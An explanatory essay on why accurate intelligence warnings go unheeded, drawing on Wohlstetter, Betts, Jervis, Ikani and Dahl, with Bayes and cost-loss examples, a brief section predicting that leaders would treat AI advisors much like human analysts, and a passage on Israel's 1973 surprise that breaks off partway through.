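# Why accurate warnings go unheeded, and whether leaders would listen to AI advisors

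## What a warning is, and when ignoring one is reasonable

A warning is a judgment, passed to someone who can act, that a specific harm is likely enough to justify acting now. The harm may be an invasion, a terrorist attack, a pandemic or a famine. Governments keep permanent offices to produce such judgments. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) lists several examples: the United States had a National Intelligence Officer for Warning from 1978 to 2011, the British Cabinet Office has an Assessments Staff, and NATO runs an Intelligence Warning System. States still suffer strategic surprise, meaning an attack or other major event that their overall policy has not prepared them for, whether or not someone foresaw it.

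Often, someone had warning of a disaster before it happened. Coyne, Bassi and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic surprise in the 21st century*, an Australian Strategic Policy Institute report, that before the attacks of 11 September 2001 the relevant information was scattered across agencies that were slow to put it together. Researchers have been trying to explain such cases since the early 1960s. Some blame the analysts, some the organisations around them, and some the leaders who receive a warning and set it aside. The problem also arises with AI, because someone in authority still has to believe an AI system that forecasts well.

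Ignoring a warning can be reasonable, because many warnings are about things that never happen, and acting on all of them would be very expensive.

### The steps from warning to action

Every warning goes through roughly the same steps. Someone collects information, analysts work out what it means, someone reports their judgment to a person with authority, and that person has to believe it and then act. The warning can fail at any of these steps.

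Intelligence collection fails most simply when an adversary hides what it is doing. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, call denial and deception the easiest way to achieve surprise. They cite Russia, which made its preparations for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine look like training exercises. An organisation may also depend on others for collection. The European Union has intelligence analysts but no power to gather primary intelligence, so it relies on what its member states share.

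Analysts can also misjudge evidence they already have. Before the Tet Offensive of 1968, American analysts in the Vietnam War detected a Communist build-up but did not expect a major attack over the Tet holiday. Britain made a subtler mistake before COVID-19. Its 2018 security risk assessment, which later leaked, ranked a pandemic among the country's top risks. But it rated the impact of pandemic influenza at 5 out of 5 and that of newly identified diseases at only 3, and the country prepared for flu.

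Delivering a warning can be difficult. Ikani recounts how Dutch intelligence got inside the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian hacking group, in 2014 and told the Americans in 2015 that the group was attacking the Democratic National Committee. That September an FBI agent called the committee's switchboard and asked for the cybersecurity team. The committee didn't have one, so the operator transferred him to the help desk. A staff member who spoke to the agent doubted that he was from the FBI and wrote a mild memo. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016, and a month later WikiLeaks published 20,000 of the stolen emails.

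Belief is harder to trace, because it happens in someone's head. Langan Riekhof and Lin give a list of reasons why leaders whom somebody has warned are surprised all the same: the warning came too early, the event looked improbable, something more urgent was going on, or the possibility did not fit the leader's agenda. (The political scientists Richard Betts and Robert Jervis made this step their subject.)

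A leader can also believe a warning and still not act. When the CIA told the White House in August 2016 that Vladimir Putin had ordered the operation to interfere in the US election, the Obama administration accepted it. A Senate committee later found that officials debated courses of action without really taking one. Decades earlier, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that people tend not to act until they are certain that the moment has come, "which is usually too late" (reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

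Each of these steps also takes time, and even a perfect warning is worth little if it comes too late to act on. The last warning messages about a Japanese attack reached Pearl Harbor on the morning of 7 December 1941, when effective military action may no longer have been possible.

### Signals, noise and Pearl Harbor

Schelling wrote that passage for the book that founded the field, Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962). Wohlstetter asks how a country that could read top-secret Japanese codes, and had so many warnings, could have been so unprepared. She explains this by distinguishing signals, the clues that point to what an adversary intends, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading material around them. In 1941 the signals existed, but other indications pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. The signals were also scattered across agencies. Bureaucracy slowed some,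 secrecy rules kept others from being shared, and nobody at the centre put them together. In the foreword, Schelling worries less about misread signals than about a "poverty of expectations", the habit of dwelling on a few well-known dangers even when others are more likely.

It can be hard to tell signal from noise. On 26 November 1941, for example, the US naval command in the Philippines cabled that its best indications put Japan's aircraft carriers still in home waters. After that, the Americans attributed no more radio signals to the carrier force, and in the following days analysts reported "No indications of any movement any Fleet units." A reader in Washington could easily conclude that the fleet had not moved, when the analysts may only have meant that they did not know.

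Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, argue that the Japanese fleet's radio silence before Pearl Harbor was itself evidence. Silence is evidence when it is more likely under one explanation than another. American analysts thought heavy radio traffic was normal in the Mandates, the Pacific islands under Japanese control, so a silent fleet was probably not there. Two American commanders in Hawaii had also written in March 1941 that a fast raiding force might reach Hawaii without any warning from intelligence. Each day of silence should therefore have made an attack on Hawaii seem somewhat more likely. The probability of each possible attack still stayed relatively low in the model, so the case for an alert rested on how bad the attack would be. Blum and Paté-Cornell knew the attack had happened when they set the model's inputs, so the exercise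 cannot prove what a careful analyst would have concluded in 1941. But it does show that an attack can be improbable and still justify a warning.

### What a fairly good warning is worth

A small calculation makes the difference clearer. The numbers in it are invented. Suppose that attacks come in 1% of months. This is the base rate, how often the event happens before anyone considers a particular warning. Suppose also that the warning system catches 90% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 10% of quiet months. Over 1,000 months the counts come out like this:

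| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| No warning | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The system gives 108 warnings and 9 of them are right, so the chance of an attack, given a warning, is 9/108, or about 8.3%. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(attack | warning) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 0.083

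A warning raises the probability of an attack from 1% to only 8.3%, because quiet months are so much more common than attacks that even a modest rate of false alarms produces many more false warnings than true ones. Many people expect a probability near 90%, but that is the share of attacks that are preceded by a warning. The warning is still useful, since an attack is much more likely after one than in a month without one, when the probability falls to about 0.1%.

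Catching every attack, with the same rate of false alarms, would raise the probability of attack after a warning only from 8.3% to 9.2%. Cutting false alarms from 10% of quiet months to 1% would raise it to about 48%, although in practice a stricter threshold usually means missing more real attacks. In a tense period, when the base rate rises to 10%, a warning from the original system means a 50% chance of attack. If a second system of the same quality also gives a warning, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the probability rises from 8.3% to 45%. That independence is a demanding condition. Two reports that trace back to the same informant count as one, and much of Blum and Paté-Cornell's model is devoted to tracking such overlaps.

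### The cost-loss rule

Whether a leader should act on an 8.3% chance of attack depends on how the cost of acting compares with the loss it would avert. Suppose acting costs C whether or not the attack comes, and averts a loss L if it does. If the probability of attack is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average. The cost-loss rule is that acting is worthwhile when C is less than p × L, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. At 8.3%, acting is worthwhile if it costs less than about a twelfth of the loss it would avert.

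Suppose mobilising the army costs $1 billion and would avert $20 billion of damage. The ratio is 5%, so the leader should mobilise at every warning. Over the 1,000 months, the leader would mobilise 108 times, 99 of them after false alarms, at a cost of $108 billion, and avert $180 billion of damage. If mobilising would avert only $10 billion, the ratio is 10%, and mobilising at every warning costs $108 billion but averts $90 billion. A leader who ignores every warning then does better, even though nine of the ten attacks will follow an ignored warning.

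The rule also explains why waiting to be sure can be a mistake. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, argues from Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Arab-Israeli war that "unambiguous warning" is a poor basis for military planning, because the search for certainty can have dire consequences. Under the rule, demanding near-certainty makes sense only if acting would be almost as bad as the disaster.

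Real decisions are more complicated than this. Acting may avert only part of the damage, so L should include only the damage that acting would prevent. Acting may also provoke the adversary. A false alarm can make the next warning harder to believe, as Israel's false alarm of May 1973 may have done. On the other hand, a leader can usually take smaller steps than full mobilisation, such as cancelling leave or moving a few ships. These cost much less, so they can be worth taking at a much lower probability.

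Waiting for more evidence is also an option. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, the analyst compares, in each period, the expected cost of sounding the alert now with that of waiting for another signal. Waiting is reasonable as long as enough time remains for the response to work. The model makes the large assumption that the analyst and the leader agree completely about costs and risks. An analyst who gets blamed for missed attacks and a leader who pays for mobilisations may well disagree about when to sound the alert.

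### Hindsight and the missing false alarms

The record of past warnings is a poor guide to how good warnings are. In the invented example, a historian who studied only the ten attacks would find a warning before nine of them and might conclude that the leaders had been foolish. The historian would miss the 99 false alarms, because nobody holds an inquiry when no attack comes. Statisticians call this selection bias. Secrecy makes it worse, since governments are more likely to keep their intelligence successes classified than their failures.

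Hindsight also distorts the picture, because once an attack has happened it is obvious which reports mattered. Wohlstetter wrote that telling the signals that matter from those that do not is "much easier after the event". Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, quote this line but complain that Wohlstetter's study still relies heavily on hindsight. To test the common belief that clear signals are always there before a failure, they used declassified State Department cables from 1973 to 1979, about 14,200 on Afghanistan and 31,300 on Iran, covering the years before the Soviet invasion and the Iranian revolution. A language model turned each cable into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm then picked out the cables that differed most from others sent around the same time.

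The unusual cables were slightly more common in the first half of the period, whereas they should cluster near the end if clear signals pile up before a disaster. Cables from 1974 and 1975 described instability under the Afghan ruler Mohammed Daoud, who then held on until 1978. Cables from 1973 and 1976 reported Iranian student protests and labour unrest that came to nothing at the time. A second test, which looked for shifts in the overall subject matter, found more of them as the crises approached, but none stood out much from earlier ones. The method is crude, because an unusual cable need not be an important one. One of the strongest outliers was about the trade in dried apricots. The study also covers only one stream of reporting on two countries. It does support the narrower point that cables in the bad years would not have looked very different, to the people reading them, from cables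 in the good years.

People who judge warnings only by outcomes will also mark down those that worked by preventing the predicted event. Ikani quotes the intelligence scholar Mary McCarthy's remark that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms". If a warning leads a government to reinforce a border and the enemy calls off the attack, people see only an expensive reinforcement and no attack.

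### Between success and failure

For these reasons Ikani argues for grading warnings on three dimensions instead of sorting them into successes and failures. The analytical dimension is whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time, the process dimension is whether their judgment reached the right people, and the political dimension is whether those people took it seriously and considered acting. Each has five grades: full success, near success, moderate success/failure, significant failure and complete failure. A warning can be a full success even if the harm still occurs. Ikani gives that grade to the American warning of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, because the Biden administration received it in time and accepted it.

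Ikani applies the scale to three cases:

| Case | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian election interference, United States, 2016 | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| Annexation of Crimea, European Union, 2014 | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

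The grades are one scholar's reading of 23 public records, and another reader might set some of them a step higher or lower. But they distinguish between cases that would otherwise all be called "failures". Better delivery would have helped the Democrats in 2015 but done little for the EU, which did receive its warnings. In October 2013 the EU's delegation in Moscow warned that Russia might use Crimea to respond if Ukraine signed an association agreement with the EU. Early in 2014 the EU's consulate in Crimea reported troop movements there. The Polish and Swedish foreign ministers, Radosław Sikorski and Carl Bildt, warned their colleagues in person. Other officials attributed the ministers' warnings to their being "Russia hawks", and several governments with close energy ties to Russia did not want to hear them.

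Of the three, Crimea is the closest to an accurate but unheeded warning. Such a warning is right about the harm and reaches someone able to act while action can still help, but that person does little or nothing. The term doesn't imply that anyone was at fault. On Ikani's scale, a leader who weighs a warning and rejects it on its substance has received it properly, even if it turns out to be true. Under the cost-loss rule, the rejection may also have been the right decision given the odds at the time. The EU's officials have a weaker defence, because many of them judged the messengers instead of the message. But they were not alone in their disbelief, as only 14% of 905 international relations scholars polled on the eve of the Russian intervention thought an annexation likely.

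## Betts and Jervis on why leaders dismiss correct estimates

The disbelief that met the Crimea warnings fits an argument Richard Betts made decades earlier. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) argued that reorganising intelligence agencies cannot prevent the worst failures, because leaders often dismiss correct estimates. An estimate is an intelligence agency's formal judgment about what is true or likely, usually with a stated level of confidence. Robert Jervis later explained why policymakers, the leaders and officials who receive estimates and decide what to do, would clash with analysts even if everyone were honest.

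### Why Betts thought failure inevitable

Betts starts with the evidence, which is usually ambiguous because analysts have either too little of it or a great deal that conflicts. If they simplify it, the leader may not see how uncertain the estimate is, but if they pass on all the ambiguity, the leader tends to fall back on intuition.

Analysts who are unsure may also hedge, which Betts calls ambivalence of judgment. Leaders learn little from a heavily hedged estimate and can use whichever part suits them. An agency can also hedge by issuing papers with different conclusions. The CIA was criticising the results of bombing in Indochina before the Tonkin Gulf crisis of August 1964, but it occasionally issued more hopeful papers. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, drew President Lyndon Johnson's attention to one of these, from June 1965.

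Reforms that might help tend to decay. They take time, money and effort, and officials let them lapse unless leaders see a practical benefit. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis (2010) gives an example from long after Betts wrote. The CIA has several times created, then abolished, a staff to evaluate its own analysis.

Betts blames leaders for most of the crucial mistakes, analysts for some and the people who collect information for few. Leaders have preconceptions, and they shape the analysis by asking questions and reacting to the answers. Betts therefore thinks intelligence failure is inseparable from policy failure. During the Vietnam War, for example, the military agencies running operations judged them more optimistically than the CIA did, and policymakers tended to prefer the optimistic version.

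### Six remedies and the problems they create

Betts examined six common remedies. Some were impractical because leaders have little time, and others solved one problem but created another. The table follows E-International Relations' summary of Betts's argument, except for the objection on incentives, which comes from Betts's later work.

| Remedy | Purpose | New problem |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case analysis | Prepare for the most dangerous reading of the evidence | All threats look equally serious, and preparing for them all is expensive |
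| Multiple advocacy | Put rival views in front of the leader | The picture gets more ambiguous, and the leader can pick the most convenient view |
| Devil's advocacy | Have someone argue against the prevailing judgment | A weak case gains credit, or the leader dismisses dissent as a routine exercise |
| Consolidation | Merge agencies or coordinate them more tightly | Useful competition shrinks, and bureaucratic rivalry returns anyway |
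| Incentives for analysts | Reward good analysis and penalise bad | Analysts can reason well and still be wrong |
| Cognitive training | Make leaders aware of their own biases | Leaders lack the time and interest, and preconceptions are hard to change |

Multiple advocacy has the most obvious appeal. The political scientist Alexander George, who proposed it in 1972, set the condition that no advocate should have much more power, information or skill than the others. Betts replied that nobody can equalise most of these by design. Even if someone could, he argued, bad arguments would gain strength along with good ones, and a leader without expertise would have to judge between experts. Johnson heard a strong case against escalation in Vietnam from George Ball, a senior State Department official, and rejected it. A magazine later published Ball's memorandum of October 1964 under the title "The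 Prophecy the President Rejected".

More advocates also give leaders more to read. Betts, who had worked briefly as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, recalled that he never had time to read all the intelligence analyses relevant to his job. A president has much less time for any one subject.

Consolidation and other structural reforms had, in effect, already been tried. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, reformers proposed several changes to Israel's intelligence system, including a central evaluation unit and a stronger research department in the foreign ministry. Betts pointed out that the United States already had equivalents of all of these, and American intelligence had failed in 1973 too.

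The case against incentives is weaker. Betts accepted that the American armed services had once damaged their own intelligence work by holding back the promotion of intelligence officers, which led able officers to avoid the job. Better incentives helped. Rewarding analysts for being right is harder. Dujmovic (2007), a CIA reviewer of Betts's book *Enemies of Intelligence*, reports that Betts warns against considering judgments sound only if they turn out to be accurate. An agency that promoted people on their last prediction would sometimes reward luck and punish good reasoning.

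Betts still thought small improvements were worth making. In *Enemies of Intelligence*, he proposes that every major estimate include the views of a generalist known for exceptional thinking, who would argue that events might break with the past. He also urges analysts to present bad news so forcefully that a policymaker cannot ignore it, which he calls "grabbing the lapels". But forceful delivery has limited effect on a leader who has reasons not to want the news.

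### Why the two roles conflict

In 1979 Jervis examined for the CIA why it had been slow to see that the Shah of Iran might fall. His book *Why Intelligence Fails* argues that analysts and leaders need different things. Analysts have to work out what the world is like, even if the answer makes every option look bad. Leaders have to choose a policy, persuade others to support it, keep it going and, as Jervis puts it, sleep at night.

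To win support, leaders tend to present a policy as better than the alternatives in every way. Jervis's example is the Cold War debate over banning nuclear tests. Supporters of a ban said that testing in the atmosphere endangered public health, that a ban would be good for national security, and that the United States could verify it. Opponents who thought a ban would weaken the country came to believe that testing was not a health hazard. There was no reason for the facts about health and the facts about security to favor the same policy, but believing that they did meant neither side had to admit that its policy would cause deaths or make the country less safe.

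The Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations both favoured a nuclear test ban, and neither welcomed analysis that a ban would be hard to verify, because it weakened the case for one. Good news can also be unwelcome if it undermines a leader's justification for a policy. The CIA told Johnson that other countries would not fall to communism if South Vietnam did, but he had justified the war by saying that they would.

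Leaders also need confidence, and honest analysis often reduces it. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, rejected the idea that presidents need warnings and conflicting views, and told the scholar Richard Neustadt, "Presidents should be given confidence." He was partly right, because a leader who was never more confident than the evidence allowed might do very little, and subordinates would notice the doubt. In the spring of 1940 Winston Churchill argued that Britain could win because bombing and guerrilla warfare could break Germany's badly overstretched economy. Jervis calls this "a complete fantasy", but the argument helped Churchill defeat the cabinet members who wanted peace talks, and Jervis thinks that was fortunate.

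Leaders don't resist all intelligence. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy gained confidence when his leading expert on the Soviet Union reported that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would remove the missiles from Cuba without an American promise to withdraw missiles from Turkey. Jervis's theory is specifically about estimates that make a chosen policy harder to defend or carry out. Leaders may ignore such estimates or press analysts to change them. Jervis also discusses that pressure, and Joshua Rovner has a separate theory of when leaders apply it.

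### How commitment changes what a leader believes

An estimate has the most influence after a leader begins to care about a problem and before the leader decides what to do. Jervis thinks this period is short. Until the autumn of 1978, President Jimmy Carter and his top assistants were too busy with other matters, especially the Camp David peace talks, to pay much attention to Iran. A CIA official told Jervis, "We could not give away intelligence on Iran before the crisis." Once the crisis came, senior officials formed their own views so quickly that it was almost immediately too late for estimates to influence them.

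Military operations show the effect of commitment most clearly, because their stages are easy to date. In the autumn of 1944 the Allies planned Operation Market Garden, an airborne attack through German-held territory to Arnhem. General Dwight Eisenhower approved it partly to maintain good relations with his British colleague Bernard Montgomery, whom he had been urging to be bolder. Shortly before the attack, code-breakers found that the Germans had more and better troops in the area than the Allies had expected. Jervis judges that Eisenhower would never have approved the plan if this information had come earlier. By then it was politically and psychologically hard to cancel, so the commanders went ahead, and the soldiers dropped at Arnhem suffered heavy losses.

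Commitment also discourages leaders from preparing an alternative. Thinking through one policy is hard enough, and if supporters hear of a Plan B they may put less effort into Plan A. The Clinton administration had no fallback when it began bombing Serbia over Kosovo in 1999, because it expected the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to give in right away. A leader who has no alternative can do little with a report that the policy is failing, and will find it painful to read.

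A leader may even understand such a report perfectly and still continue the policy. Suppose that abandoning the policy would do the leader 9 units of political damage, continuing and failing would do 10, and succeeding would do none. If the chance of success is p, the leader's expected damage from continuing is 10 × (1 − p), which is less than 9 whenever p is above 10%. Suppose also that stopping would do the country 10 units of harm, continuing and failing would do 50, and succeeding would do none. Continuing is then better for the country only if p is above 80%. If analysts correctly report a 30% chance of success, the country should stop, but the leader still does better by continuing. Jervis interprets President George W. Bush's decision to send more troops to Iraq in 2007 in roughly this way. Making the estimate more accurate or persuasive would not change the decision in such a case,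 because the leader already believes it.

In other cases organisations protect a policy by weakening the people who question it. In the 1930s a unit of Japanese military intelligence showed that the war in China was draining Japan's economy instead of securing raw materials. The army reorganised the unit and reduced its influence. The US Forest Service, founded to prevent forest fires, abolished its research arm after the researchers found that controlled fires were the best way to manage forests. Jervis uses these examples to argue that one stubborn person is seldom the cause.

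Jervis does defend leaders on one point. Many important estimates depend on general beliefs about how politics works, and a leader's beliefs may be as good as an analyst's. John McCone, the director of the CIA, expected the Soviet Union to put missiles in Cuba when the agency's own analysts did not. Both had the same evidence, but McCone believed more strongly that the nuclear balance shaped world politics. Jervis therefore thinks a leader may fairly ask about an analyst's general outlook. The EU officials who discounted the "Russia hawks" over Crimea could claim the same right, but a leader who asks about an analyst's outlook still needs to check the evidence.

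### How close analysts should be to policymakers

Leaders who reject unwelcome analysis might listen more if analysts worked closer to them, because they would know the analysts better and find the analysis more useful. But working closely with leaders may also lead analysts to say what the leaders want to hear. Americans have argued about this trade-off since 1949, when Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who had served in wartime intelligence, published *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*.

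Kent resigned in 1946 because the State Department had broken up his research unit and put its staff under the officials who made policy. According to Davis in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, Kent recommended that analysts have their own organisation, to protect their objectivity, but work hard to get guidance from policymakers, to keep their work relevant. He admitted that being too far from policymakers was the greater danger, but he thought no administrative arrangement could stop analysts from slanting their work to suit a boss who made policy.

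The political scientist Willmoore Kendall, who had briefly run a branch of the new intelligence service, attacked the book in a review the same year. Kendall thought Kent and official Washington were obsessed with predicting surprises, as if the future were "a tape all printed up inside a machine". He wanted analysts to help elected leaders influence events instead. He thought predicting that Charles de Gaulle would take power in France within six months was much less useful than identifying the factors that would decide the matter and explaining how outsiders could affect them. Analysts would then have to consider American policy and domestic politics, which Kent wanted them to leave to others.

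The distance between analysts and policymakers varied in practice. President Eisenhower's regular National Security Council meetings gave analysts a natural place to contribute, but under Kennedy's less formal style their contributions often came too late. Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, grew more worried about analysts getting close to policymakers and warned that those who did would "begin to serve power rather than truth". Robert Gates, who led the CIA's analysts from 1982 to 1986, complained instead that analysts knew how every government in the world worked except their own, and he wanted every assessment to spell out what it meant for American policy. Davis was teaching a course for experienced CIA analysts at the time, and his students regularly invoked Kent's name to resist Gates.

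Gates's campaign led the CIA to write more memoranda at the request of policy officials and to brief them more often. This is evidence that analysis becomes more popular with officials when analysts work closely with them. Davis does not show that officials also became more willing to accept estimates they disliked, which is harder to achieve.

The best distance between analysts and policymakers may also vary by country. They work more closely together in Britain than in the United States, and Lamanna (2011) attributes this to differences in government. The United States has less secrecy, a less centralised political system and larger organisations, all of which give its officials more reason to politicize intelligence, that is, to change, select or suppress analysis so that it fits a policy. Distance is partly a defence against this. The foreword to the CIA's *Intelligence Community and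 Policymaker Integration* (2014) still lists excessive closeness among current controversies, while fp21, a group that wants to reform American foreign policy, has proposed more permanent links between analysts and policy officials.

### Policymakers do their own analysis

Stephen Marrin, a scholar of intelligence, thinks this dispute overrates how much analysts matter. In his account, strategic analysis has limited influence on American foreign policy because policymakers also do their own. An intelligence estimate is redundant if it agrees with their assessment, and if it disagrees, they prefer their own. War on the Rocks gives one reason this can be sensible. A senior official may have long experience and personal relationships with foreign leaders, while the estimate comes from an anonymous analyst who may be in their mid-20s.

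Marrin applies this to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Presidents Bill Clinton and George W. Bush both knew that Osama bin Laden was a serious threat, and analysts had repeatedly told them so. According to E-International Relations, analysts warned of a possible attack inside the United States in the president's intelligence brief of 6 August 2001, but Bush's cabinet-level advisers did not meet to consider a draft policy on al-Qaeda until 4 September. Marrin argues that the failure was in policy, and that the opportunity to change course had come in 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa.

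Marrin's account fits questions on which leaders already have firm views. It allows analysts more influence where leaders have not yet made up their minds, and Jervis likewise suspects that intelligence has most influence on matters that are important but not yet pressing. Marrin also treats a general understanding of a threat as nearly a usable warning. A president can know that al-Qaeda wants to attack the United States without knowing which people to arrest. Betts, who usually blames policymakers, wrote in *Enemies of Intelligence* that the main intelligence failure before the September 11 attacks was collecting too little unambiguous information.

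### Whether "inevitable" can be refuted

Betts's claim that failures are inevitable can mean several things. If it means that some failures will always occur, it is almost certainly true but not very informative, because neither a disaster nor a long run of successes could count against it. Even if governments handled 95% of serious warnings correctly, the chance of at least one failure over 50 warnings would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

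A more interesting question is whether reform can make failures rarer. Evidence could settle that, but nobody has good figures for how many failures there have been or how many times one could have happened. Jervis says the failure rate does not appear to be falling, but admits there is no good measure of it. Someone who predicts peace every year will have an excellent record. Betts quotes a story about a British official who did this from 1903 to 1950 and boasted of having been wrong only twice.

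Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, draws another proposition from Betts's work, that accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure. This is also hard to refute, because people looking back can nearly always find a signal.

The claim that leaders are usually to blame is easier to test, because it implies that successes and failures differ mainly in how leaders responded. Scholars rarely made that comparison, even though a factor present in every failure may also be present in every success. In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 15* (Jervis, Dahl and colleagues, 2018), Jervis admits that he told others to study successes as well as failures but did not do so himself.

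### Specific warnings and deliberate choices

Erik Dahl, a former US Navy intelligence officer, compares intelligence successes with failures in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) and concludes that success requires precise, tactical intelligence and leaders who are willing to listen. American analysts had useful information and passed it on before both Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway six months later. Commanders were not receptive to the idea of a carrier attack on Pearl Harbor, but Admiral Chester Nimitz was receptive to the warnings before Midway. In terrorism cases, Dahl puts more of the blame on a lack of information specific enough to act on.

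This partial reply to Betts agrees that leaders matter but implies that better collection could prevent some attacks that better analysis could not. Even a specific warning can fail, as it did before Market Garden, when the commanders went ahead despite the code-breakers' report. The CIA's *Strategic Warning* adds that the last days before an attack do not reliably bring more specific signs, and that timing is often the hardest thing to judge.

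Dahl also needs a way to measure whether leaders are "willing to listen" that doesn't depend on the outcome. Otherwise any leader who acts counts as willing, and the theory is true by definition. Dahl makes a similar complaint about Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott, who compared pairs of warnings within the same war. They hold that the Soviet leader Joseph Stalin ignored intelligence before the German invasion of June 1941, learned from the mistake and used intelligence well four months later, in the defence of Moscow. Dahl objects that their main evidence that Stalin learned is that he listened the second time.

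Jervis's theory suggests a different explanation. To believe the June warnings, Stalin would have had to accept that his policy towards Germany had failed. The October reports that Japan would not attack Siberia let him move troops he urgently needed to defend Moscow.

Bar-Joseph has also challenged the idea that most failures are honest mistakes. *Conscious Action and Intelligence Failure* (2009), which he wrote with the political scientist Jack Levy, examines deliberate choices. According to INSS's *Sudden Attack*, a review of a later book by Bar-Joseph, failures of warning often begin with conscious actions by the heads of intelligence organisations. In 1973, for instance, Israel's military intelligence chief refused to switch on a special collection system. McDermott and Bar-Joseph, in *Intelligence Success and Failure* (2017), similarly blame motivated biases in a few key people. If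 they are right, some failures are less inevitable than Betts thought, because a government can choose its intelligence chiefs more carefully or remove bad ones. But their cases come from wars that began with a successful surprise, so they are weaker evidence of how often such people are the cause.

### What the theory predicts for any advisor

Little in Betts's or Jervis's argument depends on the advisor being human, so both should also apply to an AI advisor, meaning an AI system that gives analysis, forecasts or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. The clearest prediction is that the same estimate, from the same advisor, should change more decisions if it arrives before a leader has publicly committed to a policy than after. Greater accuracy should help most before that commitment and may help little afterwards.

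Leaders will probably also demand more evidence from an advisor who opposes their policy than from one who supports it, and prefer a confident answer to an equally well-informed one expressed in probabilities. That preference would put an AI advisor that reports its uncertainty honestly at a disadvantage.

An AI advisor could avoid some of these human difficulties. It has no promotion to lose, and it can summarise in a minute what Betts never had time to read. But the people who run it have careers, and they can replace or retrain it much as the Japanese army reorganised its troublesome unit. Leaders who doubt analysts because of their politics can doubt an AI because of the company or country that built it. And because an AI is available at any hour, a leader can keep rephrasing a question until the answer is convenient, much as multiple advocacy lets a leader choose the advisor who agrees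 with him.

These predictions would be wrong if leaders who had staked their reputations on a policy accepted a machine's advice against it as readily as leaders who had not yet decided. Jervis's account of commitment would then not apply to advice from machines, however well it describes how leaders treat human analysts.

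## Israel in 1973 and 2023: a reform that did not prevent the next surprise

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish fast day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria jointly attacked Israel and caught its army unprepared. A commission of inquiry put most of the blame on military intelligence, and Israel changed how it analysed threats. Fifty years and a day later, on 7 October 2023, the Palestinian group Hamas invaded southern Israel from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. Israeli officers had studied the first failure throughout their careers. In *50 years and one day*, Michael Milshtein (2026) recalls that shortly before the Hamas attack, senior defence officials marked the anniversary with speeches insisting that intelligence work had fundamentally changed.

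### The conception and the May alert

In 1973 the Military Intelligence Directorate, a branch of the army, judged for the whole government whether war was coming. Its analysts believed that Egypt would not attack until it had long-range aircraft or missiles that could hit Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis call this belief "the conception". The view of Egypt came from good secret information and made military sense, because Israel had destroyed the Egyptian air force on the ground in 1967. It went out of date in October 1972, when President Anwar Sadat told his generals that he would fight a limited war with the weapons he had. Because the analysts expected Syria to wait for Egypt, this outdated view led them to discount evidence of a coming attack on both fronts.

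A false alarm in the spring of 1973 made the conception look better than it was. Several reports pointed to an attack in May. Some came from Ashraf Marwan, a confidant of Sadat who spied for Israel. Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, thought war unlikely. The army's chief of staff, David Elazar, prepared for it anyway with the Blue-White alert, which cost tens of millions of Israeli pounds. No attack came, so Zeira had been right and the alert looked like a waste of money.

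Zeira later defended his reasoning with a story about two parrots, which the scholar Azar Gat repeats in INSS's *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (2024). A red parrot predicts war every day, a blue parrot predicts peace every day, and for thousands of days the blue parrot is right. The listener has to decide which one to believe. The blue parrot has the better record, but it could never warn of a war because it always predicts peace, like the British official who predicted peace every year.

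The alert did some good. As part of it, the army moved a reserve armoured brigade to a camp nearer the Golan Heights, the plateau that Israel holds on the Syrian front, and in October that brigade helped to save the Golan.

### How Israel explained away the warnings of 1973

By the autumn the evidence was plentiful, and much of it was in plain view.

| Warning | Who received it | How they explained it |
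|---|---|---|
| Syria masses troops opposite the Golan, September and October | Military Intelligence, the general staff, senior ministers | Syria feared an Israeli attack after losing 12 aircraft in an air battle on 13 September |
| King Hussein of Jordan says that Syrian forces are in attack positions, 25 September | Prime Minister Golda Meir, in a secret meeting | Syria would not fight without Egypt |
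| Egypt builds up forces along the Suez Canal | Military Intelligence, the general staff, senior ministers | An exercise, like those Egypt had held for years |
| Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov writes that the exercise may be cover for war, 1 and 3 October | His superior in Southern Command, who did not send it to headquarters | Headquarters had already called it an exercise |
| Soviet advisers' families leave Egypt and Syria, 4 and 5 October | Military Intelligence, Elazar, Meir, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan | Zeira had no good explanation but still thought war unlikely |
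| Marwan says that war will begin the next day, night of 5 October | The head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, then Meir, Dayan and Elazar | They believed it, but had only hours to mobilise |

Each explanation was plausible, since armies do hold exercises and Syria had just lost a dozen aircraft. The mistake was to judge the explanations one at a time, when together they required several unrelated events to happen in the same two weeks.

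American intelligence also gave Israeli analysts false reassurance. Shmuel Bar (2025) points out in *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"* that the Americans accepted Israel's assessment and passed it back, so the analysts' own opinion looked like independent confirmation.

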